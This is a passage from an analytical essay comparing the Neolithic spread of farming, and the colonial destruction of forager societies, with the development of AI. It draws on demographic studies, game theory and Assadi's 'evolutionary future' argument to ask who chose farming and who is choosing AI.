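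That is about 8% of the 13,000. The real share was higher, because the map leaves out every killing of fewer than six people and every massacre that the killers managed to hide. They often burned the bodies, and "dispersal" was a common euphemism for a massacre. In the whole of Australia, only one case, at Myall Creek in New South Wales in 1838, ended with any of the attackers on the gallows. Yet even if settlers in Victoria killed three times as many people as the map shows, they would account for only about a quarter of the loss. (McCalman and Smith also cite an estimate that massacres killed 11% of the Aboriginal population in 1836 alone. This can't be right if the map is even roughly complete, since it has only 169 victims in Victoria for the whole of the 1830s.)

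Most of the others probably died of disease and hunger, or were never born. Sheep and their owners took over the water and hunting grounds. McCalman and Smith report that women of childbearing age suffered most on the frontier, and that many became infertile, died young or disappeared. Some of the missing may have been living in the bush, where officials didn't count them.

Here too, Britain intervened from afar, insisting in 1839 on the appointment of a Protector of Aborigines to try to avoid a repeat of the destruction in Tasmania. Sheep farmers opposed the scheme, and it ended after ten years without stopping the deaths. From the 1860s, a government board ran reserves that provided food and schooling, and residents of one reserve, Coranderrk, grew hops. But in 1886 a law forced people of mixed descent to leave the reserves, separating them from their relatives. Officials then denied many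 of them pensions and land grants because they were not white enough.

In the 2021 census, about 66,000 people in Victoria, or about 1% of the state's population, identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. That is slightly more than the estimated population in 1770. Some have roots in other parts of Australia, and many also have European ancestors. In November 2025, 190 years after colonists arrived with sheep, Victoria signed Australia's first formal treaty with Aboriginal people.

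### Epidemics and recovery in South America

In lowland South America, some peoples met outsiders so recently that researchers could interview the survivors. The anthropologists Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado interviewed the northern Ache of Paraguay, who lived entirely by hunting and gathering until the 1970s. Within a few years of peaceful contact, about 38% of them had died, mostly of respiratory infections. The survivors moved to reservations, where they planted crops and had some access to medicine, and their numbers grew quickly. Violence had been the leading cause of death in the forest, and Paraguayans had shot many of the victims. Settling ended much of this killing.

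The Ache had no gardens, but most of the peoples in the larger studies grew manioc or other crops as well as hunting and fishing. Those studies are therefore better evidence about isolated peoples in general than about foragers.

Marcus Hamilton, Robert Walker and Dylan Kesler (2014) examined census records for 238 surviving Indigenous populations in Brazil. All had suffered heavy losses during or soon after contact, yet most were growing again within ten years. A population that loses 40% of its members and then grows by 3.5% a year returns to its old size in about fifteen years, although this growth doesn't make up for the loss to people whose parents died.

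The word "surviving" matters here because a people that died out has no later census. The Brazilian anthropologist Darcy Ribeiro found that 87 of the 230 Indigenous peoples in Brazil in 1900 had disappeared by 1957. A study that followed all 230 would have found that more than a third never recovered.

The danger has since diminished. Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015) compiled records of 117 epidemics in the Amazon region between 1875 and 2008. Measles, influenza and malaria caused about three quarters of the deaths. Epidemics were less deadly in later years and among peoples who had been in peaceful contact with outsiders for longer. Vaccines and doctors probably explain part of this. In Brazil's 2022 census, nearly 1.7 million people identified as Indigenous, many times the number in the 1950s, though some of the increase came from changes in how the census counted them.

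### Evictions in the name of conservation

Governments have continued to remove foragers from their land within living memory, often to create wildlife parks. The Batwa once lived by hunting and gathering in the mountain forests around Africa's Great Lakes. Farmers had been clearing these forests for centuries. In 1991, Uganda turned two of the last large ones, Bwindi and Mgahinga, into national parks, largely to protect mountain gorillas. Some farmers with fields inside the parks received compensation, but most Batwa received nothing because the law did not recognise foraging as a basis for owning land.

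Many foragers who lost their land became squatters and casual labourers on other people's farms. In a small survey from 2005, Balenger and colleagues estimated that 59% of children in landless Batwa families died before the age of five, compared with 18% in families that had been given land. Charities that provided land may have helped in other ways too, so the land need not explain the whole difference. Still, such a large gap suggests that conditions after an eviction strongly affect child survival, and that giving families even a little farmland can save many children after the forest is lost.

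Courts have since ruled in favor of the Batwa, but the rulings have had little practical effect so far. Uganda's Constitutional Court found in 2021 that they were entitled to redress, and the government appealed. In 2024 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights published a decision that the Democratic Republic of Congo had violated the rights of the Batwa it expelled from Kahuzi-Biega National Park.

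The most famous legal victory of this kind was in Botswana. The British created the Central Kalahari Game Reserve in 1961, partly so that the San who lived there could keep hunting. In 1997 and 2002, Botswana's government moved nearly all of them to settlements outside the reserve. It also sealed the borehole that was their main source of water. The government argued that services in such a remote place cost too much and that the residents' way of life no longer suited a wildlife reserve.

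In December 2006 the High Court ruled two to one that the San had lawfully occupied the land and that the government had removed them without their consent. It also held that the government did not have to restore water or other services. Officials then let only the people named in the case return freely, and required others, including some of those people's children, to get permits. In 2011, after going back to court, the San won the right to use a borehole at their own expense. In 2014 the government banned hunting in nearly the whole country.

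Pitseng Gaoberekwe, a San man, died in 2021, and his family wanted to bury him in the reserve. Botswana's courts refused to allow it. His body lay in a mortuary for almost three years, until December 2024, when the new president, Duma Boko, who had once represented the San as a lawyer, let the burial go ahead.

There is little data on these people's health before the removals, so the effects on them are harder to measure than the effects on the Batwa. The new settlements had clinics and schools, which some residents valued. But there was very little work, and visitors described a lot of drinking.

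### Health gaps today

Ian Anderson and colleagues (2016) carried out the broadest comparison of Indigenous people's health, covering 28 populations in 23 countries, in a collaboration between *The Lancet* and Australia's Lowitja Institute. Life expectancy was lower than for other people in the same country in 16 of the 18 populations with data, and infant mortality was higher in 18 of 19. The Baka, forest foragers in Cameroon, had one of the widest gaps, with a life expectancy about 21 years below that of their neighbours. But most of the people in the study come from farming or herding societies, so the averages can't show how losing a foraging life affected health.

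Australia is a better case, since all Aboriginal people there descend from people who lived mainly by foraging in 1788. Official estimates for 2020 to 2022 put life expectancy at 71.9 years for Indigenous boys and 75.6 for girls, between eight and nine years less than for other Australians. The government has promised to close the gap by 2031, but the Productivity Commission, which monitors progress, reported in 2025 that this target was not on track.

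Yet 72 years is nearly three times the median of about 26 that researchers have found among recent foragers. Aboriginal Australians fare worse than their neighbours but far better than almost any forager in the past. The comparison with past foragers gives real support to Barnett's claim that the change was good overall. But it spans seven or eight generations, and most of the people in between had neither the foraging life nor modern medicine.

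### Where foragers kept some land

In a few places the newcomers didn't destroy forager societies. Adhikari (2014) discusses several of these exceptions in *'We are Determined to Exterminate Them'*, an introduction to case studies by other historians.

The clearest case of foragers losing land without a campaign of killing is Ghanzi, in what is now western Botswana, where Boer cattle farmers settled among the San in the late nineteenth century. The farmers were isolated and poor, lived in huts like those of the San, and hunted for part of their food. They left wide stretches of unfenced bush between their farms and had little reason to take more land, because they had little chance to sell cattle. They also needed San workers, and the San became their dependants. Missionaries, and later the League of Nations, helped to restrain the settlers.

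Useful labour protected foragers elsewhere too. Cattle farmers in the remote parts of Western Australia treated Aboriginal people harshly, but they couldn't find enough other workers, so they had an interest in keeping them alive and often on their own country. A labour shortage didn't always protect foragers, though. German settlers in South West Africa, now Namibia, were desperately short of workers after 1908, but the authorities still persecuted the San, whom they considered incapable of regular work. The authorities spared the Damara, another foraging people, whom they thought of as born servants.

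Where foragers hold legal title today, the land is usually dry, remote or otherwise unattractive to farmers. Aboriginal people own about half of Australia's Northern Territory under a 1976 law, and most of that land is desert or savanna. In 2011 the Hadza of Tanzania, who had lost most of their territory to herders and farmers, gained communal title to about 20,000 hectares in the Yaeda valley. A local organisation helped them map the land and apply. Outsiders have since paid them, through carbon credits, to keep the trees there standing.

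Legal title to land protects foragers only as far as some authority enforces it. Bushmanland was legally a reserve, but settlers rode in anyway. The Ogiek, who traditionally hunted and gathered honey in Kenya's Mau forest, won a judgment from the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights in 2017 and an order for land and compensation in 2022, but Kenya evicted more of them in 2023. The foragers who have done best had land that few others wanted or did work that their neighbours needed, and usually also had a distant government or court that could make those neighbours obey. The foragers controlled none of these conditions, which matters for anyone hoping that humans could rely on similar protection.

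### How much depended on guns, markets and disease

The farmers who entered Europe 8,500 years ago had no muskets, horses or wool trade. If these caused the foragers' disasters at the Cape and in Victoria, the historical record could make the first farmers look much worse than they were.

Adhikari has given different accounts of what caused the violence. In his article on the Cape, he attributed it less to world markets than to the much older displacement of foragers by farmers. In his 2014 essay, he called the international market for livestock products the main cause of such conflicts. There he contrasted commercial ranchers with subsistence herders, who had less use for a surplus, advanced more gradually, and often traded with foragers or took them in as clients.

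The case for the later view is strong. Colonists with guns arrived in Tasmania in 1803, but fighting stayed limited and local until sheep farming took off in 1817. Settlers then destroyed Aboriginal society in about fifteen years. At the Cape, where farmers could sell less, the same result took well over a century, which suggests that markets determined the speed.

The speed of the frontier made a great difference to the foragers in its path. A San band in the dry interior might use 400 square kilometres, an area about 20 kilometres across. The first farmers in Europe advanced at an average of roughly a kilometre a year, and at that pace the frontier would take twenty years to cross the band's territory. The Queensland frontier moved up to 300 kilometres a year in the early 1860s, and at that top speed it would cross the same territory in less than a month. A band with twenty years could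 trade with the newcomers, marry some of them or arrange to share a neighbour's hunting grounds.

The Cape allows a rough comparison between European settlers and the herders and farmers who came before them. Khoikhoi herders and Bantu-speaking farmers moved into southern Africa about 2,000 years ago, without guns or horses. They fought the San, but they also married them and paid them to bring rain. By the time Europeans landed in 1652, the herders and farmers had pushed the San off much of the best land. Tens of thousands of San still lived as foragers then, but hardly any did two centuries later. The comparison is slightly too favorable to the earlier farmers, because their crops grew badly in the western Cape and they had less reason to want the land there.

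Disease probably also made the recent cases worse than the early spread of farming. Smallpox and measles caused much of the harm in Australia and the Americas, where people had never been exposed to them. Sikora and colleagues (2025) searched the remains of more than 1,300 ancient people in Europe and Asia for traces of microbes. The earliest diseases they found that spread from animals date from about 6,500 years ago, a thousand years after farmers reached central Europe. Some infections leave no DNA, so earlier epidemics are possible, but there is no good reason to assume one on the scale of Victoria's.

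Other differences point the opposite way. Neolithic Europe had no governors who might punish a massacre and no missionaries who might report one. The British brought both to the Cape, and killings by official commandos fell by more than four fifths. Most early European farmers also grew crops, and crop farmers occupy land more thoroughly than ranchers because they live more densely and stay in one place. On part of the American Great Plains, cattlemen leased grazing from Native Americans for some years, but the smallholders who came after them finished destroying the Native societies there.

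Colonial death rates are therefore a poor guide to what happened on the Danube. However, the conflict that led to those deaths did not depend on guns. Settlers took land near water, and the game left. Hungry foragers nearby then killed cattle, and the owners and their relatives went after them. Stone Age farmers also had cattle, axes and relatives to fight alongside them, and the mass graves at Talheim and Schöneck-Kilianstädten show that they were willing to massacre each other.

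## Whether anyone chose farming, and who is choosing AI

Barnett calls the rise of farming a trade, in which his ancestors gave up the world they knew in return for material progress. One reader of his essay objected that people took up farming because they expected to eat the bread, and would probably have stopped if they had known it would lead to invasion and replacement. Barnett agreed that they understood their trade less well than people today understand theirs. Another reader said that most of our ancestors never made the trade, but stayed foragers until farmers outnumbered them and killed or outcompeted them. Barnett answered that the vast majority of humanity is not developing AI either, so only a small number of people are making the trade this time too.

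This reply makes farming and AI more alike, which helps the analogy. But accepting it means giving up the idea that the people affected agreed to either change. If a man sells his neighbour's house and keeps the money, the neighbour has not made a trade. When Barnett says at the end of *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* that he is happy to take the trade, he can speak only for himself. As co-founder of a company that wants to automate work, he is also closer than most people to the small number who are making the trade.

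He could answer that his argument never depended on consent. Premise 2 is that farming was good overall, and something can be good overall even if nobody agreed to it. This is consistent, but it means he has to defend both changes by their results, and calling them trades adds nothing to his argument.

The reader who raised the objection also admitted that it is weakened because "our" ancestors are mostly the people who farmed. Ancient DNA confirms this for much of Europe. The foragers who resisted farming have few descendants to speak for them.

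Part of the disagreement is about what "choose" means. It could mean that a forager decided to plant some barley, that she foresaw what planting would lead to, that she was free to refuse and go on living as before, or that foragers decided together whether farming should spread. The evidence suggests that foragers often chose farming only in the first sense.

### Choosing to plant

Foragers understood that plants grow from seeds, so the people who first sowed cereals did it on purpose, but they probably created crops by accident. The ears of wild wheat and barley break apart when they ripen and scatter their grain, but a few mutant plants hold on to it. Someone who cuts ripe ears with a sickle therefore gathers a disproportionate amount of grain from the mutants, and if she sows some of it, next year's patch contains more of them. After enough harvests, nearly all the plants hold their grain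 and can't spread without human help.

In 1990, Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies estimated from experiments with wild cereals that the plants could be domesticated in less than two centuries. Dorian Fuller, Michael Purugganan and other researchers later measured ancient grains and ears from dated sites and found that domestication took about two or three thousand years. The crops evolved no faster than wild species do under natural selection, which is evidence against deliberate breeding.

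*A systematic review of wild grass exploitation* describes how different areas of the Near East took different paths to farming. *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering* divides the shift into small steps, each of which gave people a little more control over their food. A family might begin by protecting a good stand of wild barley, then scatter seed on bare ground nearby, and some generations later clear new ground for it. Each step could be a sensible choice by the person who took it, but nobody had to choose between foraging and farming as ways of life.

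The obvious reason to take these steps would be to get more food for less work. The economist Samuel Bowles tested this in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive* (2011). He used data on recent foragers and on farmers with only hand tools to calculate how many calories each got per hour of labour. He included the time spent husking and grinding, which sometimes took half of a farmer's working hours, and subtracted the grain that was used as seed or rotted in storage.

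Crops returned about 1,040 kilocalories an hour and wild foods about 1,660. Farmers also depend on fewer species, so a bad year hurts them more, and they have to wait months for a harvest. Adjusted for risk and delay, farming returned slightly less than three fifths as much as foraging.

The average for wild foods comes from only a handful of groups, which differ a great deal. But most of the likely errors make early farming look better than it probably was, because the farming figures come from recent farmers, who have metal tools and crops that people have improved over thousands of years.

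It could still make sense to farm a little. A woman might get 2,000 kilocalories an hour from hunting, 1,500 from gathering nuts and 700 from digging roots, when she could get 1,000 from growing barley. If she splits her time equally between the three kinds of foraging, she averages 1,400 an hour, which is more than she would get from barley. She would still get more food by growing barley in the hours she spends digging roots. But she would get less if she also gave up nuts or hunting, so self-interest explains why she would plant a small plot but not why she would farm full time.

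Matranga (2024), in *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, proposes that foragers had a reason to settle down even without a better harvest. As seasons grew more different, they had to store food for the lean months, and they had good reason to stay near their stores. Once they had settled and learned to store food, they could develop farming more easily. Matranga compares climate data with the dates at which farming began around the world, and finds that farming was more likely to emerge where seasons differed more, and that neighbouring groups there adopted it faster. If the theory is right, early farmers may have accepted a worse diet on average in return for fewer hungry winters, which a reasonable person could knowingly choose.

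Even a family that wanted to farm needed its neighbours to leave the crop alone. *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property* (Bowles and Choi, 2019) describes two Batek men in Malaysia who planted rice. The Batek are foragers who share any large amount of food. The rest of the group harvested the rice and felt obliged to share it with everyone, so the two men gave up. In a camp of ten families that share equally, a family that plants alone keeps a tenth of what it grows.

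Bowles and Choi argue that this is why so few groups invented farming, perhaps a dozen at most, although thousands had suitable plants and the necessary knowledge. Private property benefits a family only when enough others respect it, because a family that claims its own harvest when nobody else does gets into constant quarrels. A group can therefore keep a custom even if many members would be content with a different one.

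In Bowles and Choi's model, change begins when enough families happen to break with custom at the same time. Suppose each family has a 10% chance of doing so in a given year, and half of the families must do it together. In a camp of six families, at least three will do it in about 1.6% of years, or roughly once in sixty years. In a village of a hundred families, the expected wait for fifty to do it together by chance is far longer than the age of the universe. Bowles and Choi admit this difficulty and suggest that people in the larger villages of southwestern Asia, some of whom already hunted gazelle together with elaborate traps, may have talked the matter over as equals and agreed on new rules.

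That would be a real collective choice, though a local one. A village that agreed to let each family keep its own barley was not deciding what should happen to foragers on the Danube three thousand years later.

### Foreseeing the result

Farming spread too slowly for the people who started it to see what it would lead to. A population that grows by 0.1% a year hardly changes in a lifetime but is about 7.4 times larger after 2,000 years. Suppose that 1,000 farmers whose numbers grow at this rate share a region with 1,000 foragers whose numbers stay the same. After 2,000 years, farmers make up 88% of the people there, even if no forager ever took up farming, moved away or was killed by a farmer. This majority would result from population growth, so it wouldn't show that most people had preferred farming.

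Real encounters between farmers and foragers were quicker and rougher. Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, adapted a pair of equations that ecologists use for species competing over the same territory. If H is the number of foragers and F the number of farmers, then each year they change by roughly:

change in H = a·H·(1 − H/K) − d·H·F

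change in F = b·F·(1 − F/L) + n·d·H·F − e·H·F

The first part of each line is ordinary growth, at rates a and b, which slows as the population nears the number the land can feed (K foragers or L farmers). The rest describes contact. Foragers disappear at a rate d that depends on how many foragers and farmers there are, a fraction n of those foragers become farmers, and contact also removes some farmers at a rate e. "Disappear" covers violence, disease, the loss of hunting grounds and moving away. The farmers' growth rate also includes new arrivals from elsewhere.

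Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues then looked for the values that best matched radiocarbon dates from three regions. These are the average results:

| Region | Farmers outnumbered foragers after | Foragers disappeared after |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Iberia | about 175 years | about 340 years |
| Kyushu, Japan | about 420 years | about 520 years |
| Denmark | about 460 years | about 735 years |

The Danish figure is the least certain, because foragers had disappeared by the end of the period in fewer than half of the simulations that fitted the evidence.

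These results can't settle how many foragers willingly took up farming. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues let n vary only between 0 and 30%, so they assumed from the start that at least 70% of the foragers who disappeared did not become farmers. They also considered only outcomes in which the farmers survived in the long run. They had just 58 dates from Kyushu and about a hundred from Denmark, and many combinations of parameter values fitted them.

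In all three regions, the best fits began with about one farmer for every seven foragers, so the first foragers to meet farmers would have seen them as a small minority. Even in Iberia, where the change was fastest, farmers took about seven generations to become the majority. Foragers could have driven the farmers out most easily in the early generations, when they had the least reason to try.

Their descendants probably understood what was happening, but by then it was too late for understanding to help much. Foragers in Denmark lived within reach of farmers for a thousand years before farming arrived there. At the Cape, Koerikei could say exactly what the farmers were doing to his people's country.

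### Being able to refuse

The best-known argument that people chose whether to farm is in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), by the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow. They reject the idea that people were trapped in farming once they had sown the first seeds. In their account, people in many places grew some crops for thousands of years without depending on them, and moved in and out of farming as it suited them. Indigenous Californians knew about maize, which people farther inland grew, but did not take it up. Graeber and Wengrow think this was deliberate.

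They also point to Britain, where Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller found in 2012 that people largely stopped growing cereals around 3300 BCE and gathered hazelnuts instead. If that is right, the people who built Stonehenge had stopped growing crops. But they kept their cattle and pigs, so they had not gone back to living by foraging alone. Other archaeologists have also found that cereal growing continued in parts of Scotland.

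Other groups gave up farming at an earlier stage. Bowles and Choi mention people at Ohalo II, in what is now Israel, who cultivated wild cereals 23,000 years ago. Nothing comparable appears in the area for the next 8,000 years. The Natufians, from the same region, seem to have begun cultivating during a warm spell between 15,000 and 13,000 years ago and then stopped. Bowles and Choi treat these as false starts by people who did not yet have the customs to support farming. Graeber and Wengrow would be more inclined to say that these people changed their minds. The physical evidence, such as grinding stones and charred seeds, is compatible with both explanations.

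These cases show that people could stop farming, at least for a time. *Spread of the cycles*, a study of feedback in human history, explains why this freedom might not last. When few people live in an area, foraging gives a good return. As their numbers rise, wild food becomes scarce while there is still plenty of land to plant, so some farming becomes worthwhile. If their numbers fall, they can go back to foraging. But farming allows numbers to rise much further. If a valley's wild food can support 50 people and its fields support 500, any one family could return to foraging, but 450 people would starve if everyone did.

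Whether people can refuse farming also depends on their neighbours. The Moriori descended from Polynesian farmers who settled the cold Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, around 1500. Their crops would not grow there, so they lived by fishing, gathering and hunting seals. They also gave up war. This worked for more than three centuries because nobody else could easily reach them. In 1835 about 900 Māori from the mainland arrived with guns on a European ship. The Moriori decided in council to keep their law against killing. The invaders killed more than two hundred of them and enslaved the rest.

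The Moriori came closer to choosing in all four senses than almost any other foragers on record. They discussed what was happening, foresaw some of the danger and chose peace together, but that decision protected them only if the other side also chose peace.

### When every band chooses and nobody gets what they want

A simple game shows how free choices can produce a result that everyone dislikes. Two bands live side by side, and each can forage or farm. The numbers stand for how well each band lives:

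| | Band B forages | Band B farms |
|---|---|---|
| **Band A forages** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Band A farms** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by farming whether B forages (4 rather than 3) or farms (2 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both bands farm and get 2 each, although both would have had 3 if they had gone on foraging. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. Both bands know the payoffs and neither is coerced, so foreseeing the result probably would not have been enough to make people stop farming.

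The zero needs explaining, since a band doesn't starve just because its neighbours grow wheat. Rowthorn and Seabright (2010), in *Property Rights, Warfare and the Neolithic Transition*, explain it by the effort farmers must put into defence. Foragers under attack can flee into the forest, but farmers who fled would lose their houses, herds and stores, so they have to build walls and keep watch. A community that has trained and armed men to guard its grain can also send them to raid its neighbours. Once some groups farm and arm themselves, the others are in danger unless they do the same.

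Rowthorn and Seabright show mathematically that better farming can then make everyone poorer for a while. As harvests improve, there is more to steal, so communities spend more time and food on protecting them. At first, this extra defence can use up more than the whole improvement in the harvest. People end up better off only once farming has become much more productive. This would explain why early farmers had poorer health than foragers and why farming spread anyway. It does not require more frequent wars, because guarding takes time and food even when no one attacks.

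The evidence for the theory is mixed. Early farmers at Jericho built a thick wall and cut a huge ditch into rock without metal tools, and the villagers of Banpo in China also dug a large ditch. But some archaeologists think Jericho's wall was built to hold back floods and mud. Rowthorn and Seabright acknowledge that foragers may already have been running short of game, and that population growth could have wiped out the gains from farming even without raiders.

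The game also describes some places better than others. Suppose a band that forages while the other band farms gets 2.5, because it lives in a marsh that farmers don't want or because the farmers buy its fish. It then does better to keep foraging, since farming too would give it only 2. The game ends with one band farming and the other foraging. This looks more like the wetlands of the lower Rhine, or the Agta before settlers crowded them, than like the fertile soils of Germany.

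### Assadi's evolutionary future

The game has two players, but the spread of farming involved thousands of groups over thousands of years. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Center for the Governance of AI, Assadi uses it as the main historical example of what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition means that "the world develops in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". Farmers could feed more people on the same land than foragers could, so they tended to win fights over it, and foragers had to move, die or farm. Assadi objects to Diamond calling farming a mistake, because a mistake is something somebody decides to do.

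This claim is about control rather than value, so an evolutionary future could still be good. Assadi points out that the present world contains many good things even though competition largely produced it. He adds only that competing well and being good are different properties, so it would be odd if they always went together. Barnett could accept the whole argument and reply that the last future nobody chose turned out well.

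In Assadi's less comfortable examples from the future, digital minds that can copy and modify themselves might compete for work. Those that cared about anything else would gradually lose out, much as whales lost their legs. In an extreme case he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the minds might stop being conscious because consciousness didn't help them earn a living. Barnett expects the future's joys and friendships to belong mostly to digital people, so that loss would remove the value his optimism depends on, and it could happen without any of the minds wanting it.

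Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. Each would change a different part of the game between the two bands.

A world government could ban a practice that gives an advantage to whoever adopts it. In the game, if a ruler takes more than 2 from any band that farms, each band does better by foraging, whatever the other band does.

Strong coordination could achieve the same without a ruler. Assadi gives the example of fishermen in Alanya, Turkey, who divided the sea into numbered places, drew lots for them, moved along one place each day and enforced the arrangement themselves. Similarly, a penalty between 1 and 2 can keep both bands foraging, but only if they trust each other. If each band expects the other to forage, neither gains by farming, but if either expects the other to farm, both will.

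A strong defensive advantage would let a group ignore its competitors, so a band that foraged alone would get a payoff above zero. Foragers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean had this advantage as long as farmers lacked the ships to reach them, and the Moriori had it until 1835.

Assadi assumes that without any of these conditions competition will decide the future. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least the chance that all three are missing. Someone might think that there is a 30% chance of a world government, a 40% chance of strong coordination if there is no such government, and a 20% chance of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither. The chance that all three are missing is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34%. To get it below 5% with equal chances for each, one would have to put every one of them above 63%. (Human extinction or a seizure of power by AI would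 end the story early, so Assadi would multiply the result by the chance that neither happens first.)

The numbers are each person's own estimates, and Assadi recommends none. The conditions also wouldn't guarantee a well-chosen future. A world government might choose badly, or last a million years and then break up with most of history still to come. But the calculation makes it hard to be sure that humanity will choose its future, because that would require confidence in a kind of coordination that has never existed on that scale.

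Farming is a good but imperfect example for Assadi. His claim that "almost no one would have chosen" it is a guess, since nobody can ask the people involved. Many adopters wanted what farming gave them, and someone facing hunger might have chosen it. His claim is safer for what came later, such as kings, slavery and epidemics. Ben Garfinkel, who supervised Assadi's research, lists several of these and says no one decided they should happen.

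Garfinkel thinks humanity has never controlled its future, since no generation really gets to choose the future while competition is strong. People often say that AI may cause humanity to lose control, but he thinks it is clearer to worry that people will have unusually little influence over their own lives, that they will dislike the world they live in, or that humanity will miss a rare chance to take control for the first time. Any of these could happen even if AI systems do what their users want.

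He also treats whether AI will turn out worse than farming and whether people have less say in AI than they had in farming as separate questions. He thinks AI could turn out much worse by our values than farming did by the foragers' values, because AI systems need not share the biases that biology gives to human values.

### Who decides about AI

People are building powerful AI much more deliberately than they took up farming. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, train the most capable systems. These companies have budgets, directors and launch dates, so there are records of when their work began, whereas archaeologists have to infer when farming began from remains such as charred seeds.

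AI developers also have far more warning than the first farmers did. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They may have been wrong about the risk, but they had considered it before their companies went on to build more powerful systems. They have often said that if they stopped, less careful competitors would take their place. The same reasoning would lead a band to take up farming because it expected another band to do so.

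Most people have no such role, but many of them use the results. By October 2025, 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI. Using it is a choice only in the limited sense that planting a little barley was. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a letter has not agreed to let machines run the world, just as the woman who swapped roots for barley had not agreed to live under a king. Refusing to use AI offers little protection, since a translator who avoids it can still lose her customers to a company that uses it.

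In surveys, many people say they want AI to develop more slowly or under firmer rules. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. Americans were more worried than people in most of the 25 countries Pew surveyed that year, where a median of 34% were more concerned, a median of 16% were more excited, and the largest group felt both equally. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly.

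The survey closest to the question of succession is from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI. The institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. About 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

A campaign group's poll deserves some suspicion, and few people will say they want a dangerous machine before anyone has shown it to be safe. Respondents give up nothing by telling an interviewer that progress should wait, and they might answer differently if waiting meant a later cure for a parent's illness. None of these surveys included a question about whether AI should succeed humanity. But their results are consistent enough to rule out the claim that the American public has consented to the fastest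 possible development. Barnett doesn't make that claim. He says only that a few people are making the trade, and the survey results suggest that many of the others would want it made under different conditions.

### Whether people can decide together this time

Assadi writes that Stone Age technology did not allow humanity to choose between farming and foraging. A band in Anatolia could not have made an agreement with bands in Spain, because it did not know they existed. It also could not have enforced one, because anyone with a pouch of seed could start to farm.

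Neither obstacle is as serious today. Governments can talk to each other within minutes, and they have sometimes agreed to give up useful technology. Assadi mentions the campaign against CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer, and the similar rules against human cloning in very different countries. The most advanced AI also needs things that are much harder to get than seed. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of the best chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The data centres that hold the chips are enormous and use as much electricity as a city. One commenter on Barnett's revised essay noted that most people who want a pause propose limiting the supply of chips, and that this would also slow robotics.

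Attempts to coordinate have had modest results so far. More than 30,000 people signed a March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, but no leading laboratory paused. No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system a company may build.

Assadi describes two reasons why even rational rivals fail to agree. Each side may have information that it can't reveal without weakening itself, and neither can be sure that the other will keep its word later. One proposed remedy is for each country to deposit a large sum that it forfeits if it breaks the agreement. This would add the missing penalty to the game, but someone would still have to detect the cheating.

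A programming contest in 2015 showed how hard that can be. Contestants wrote software that was supposed to check, under an imaginary treaty, whether objects a country handed over were real nuclear warheads. The winning program looked legitimate to expert readers but would accept an object with hardly any nuclear material in it. Checking what a rival is doing inside a data centre could be harder still, and Assadi thinks it premature to assume that future technology will favour openness over deception.

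The dispute also depends on what each side would gain by going ahead alone. In the game, the band that farms alone gets a payoff of 4. If a country that builds superhuman AI alone would probably lose control of it, its payoff might be 1. It would then do better to hold back as long as its rival did, and the two countries would need reassurance about each other more than the threat of punishment. A government that expects to gain from winning the race is therefore in a different game from one that expects to lose control of the AI that wins it.

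Barnett and his colleagues claim that if we don't bring about the revolution, others will. This was true of farming for any single band. The claim is harder to combine with Barnett's case against a pause, because a pause could shut off most economic growth only if enough governments could agree on one and enforce it.

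## Whether later gains justify the losses

Hardly anyone chose the rise of farming foreseeing its consequences, so the case for it has to rest on its results, which people judge very differently. Jared Diamond (1987), in *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race*, called farming "in many ways a catastrophe from which we have never recovered". He blamed it for disease, despotism and inequality between classes and sexes, and thought a small elite gained while most people lost. Barnett, by contrast, thinks farming was good overall.

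Diamond and Barnett are partly talking about different people. Diamond compares foragers with the farmers who came after them, while Barnett looks back from a world with antibiotics. Both could be right if the gains came late enough, so the timing of the gains matters a great deal.

### How long the gains took

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote *Has Life Gotten Better?* to look at all of human history, because most graphs of human progress begin in 1800 or later. He concludes that life probably got worse when farming began, and that how it changed over the next several thousand years is very unclear. Life then improved quickly after the Industrial Revolution, and he thinks it is now better than it has ever been.

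His best-supported comparison is between foragers and people in rich countries. In *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?*, he averages figures for recent foragers and finds that about 35% died before age 15, compared with under 1% in rich countries today. Two foraging peoples in Australia, the Tiwi and the Murngin, had 160 and 330 violent deaths a year per 100,000 people. His highest estimate for the United States today is about 35.

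The long period in between is much harder to judge. Karnofsky's *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?* finds no clear immediate benefit to the average person from settling down to farm, but several harms, including slavery, permanent rulers and perhaps twice as many violent deaths. Child mortality looks flat from about 400 BCE until modern times, and so does height in Europe from about the year 1. Incomes rose at some point before the year 1, stayed level until 1000, then grew by about 20% by 1300 and another 20% by 1700. Karnofsky marks eight of his sixteen aspects of life "unknown", including friendship, mental health and meaning.

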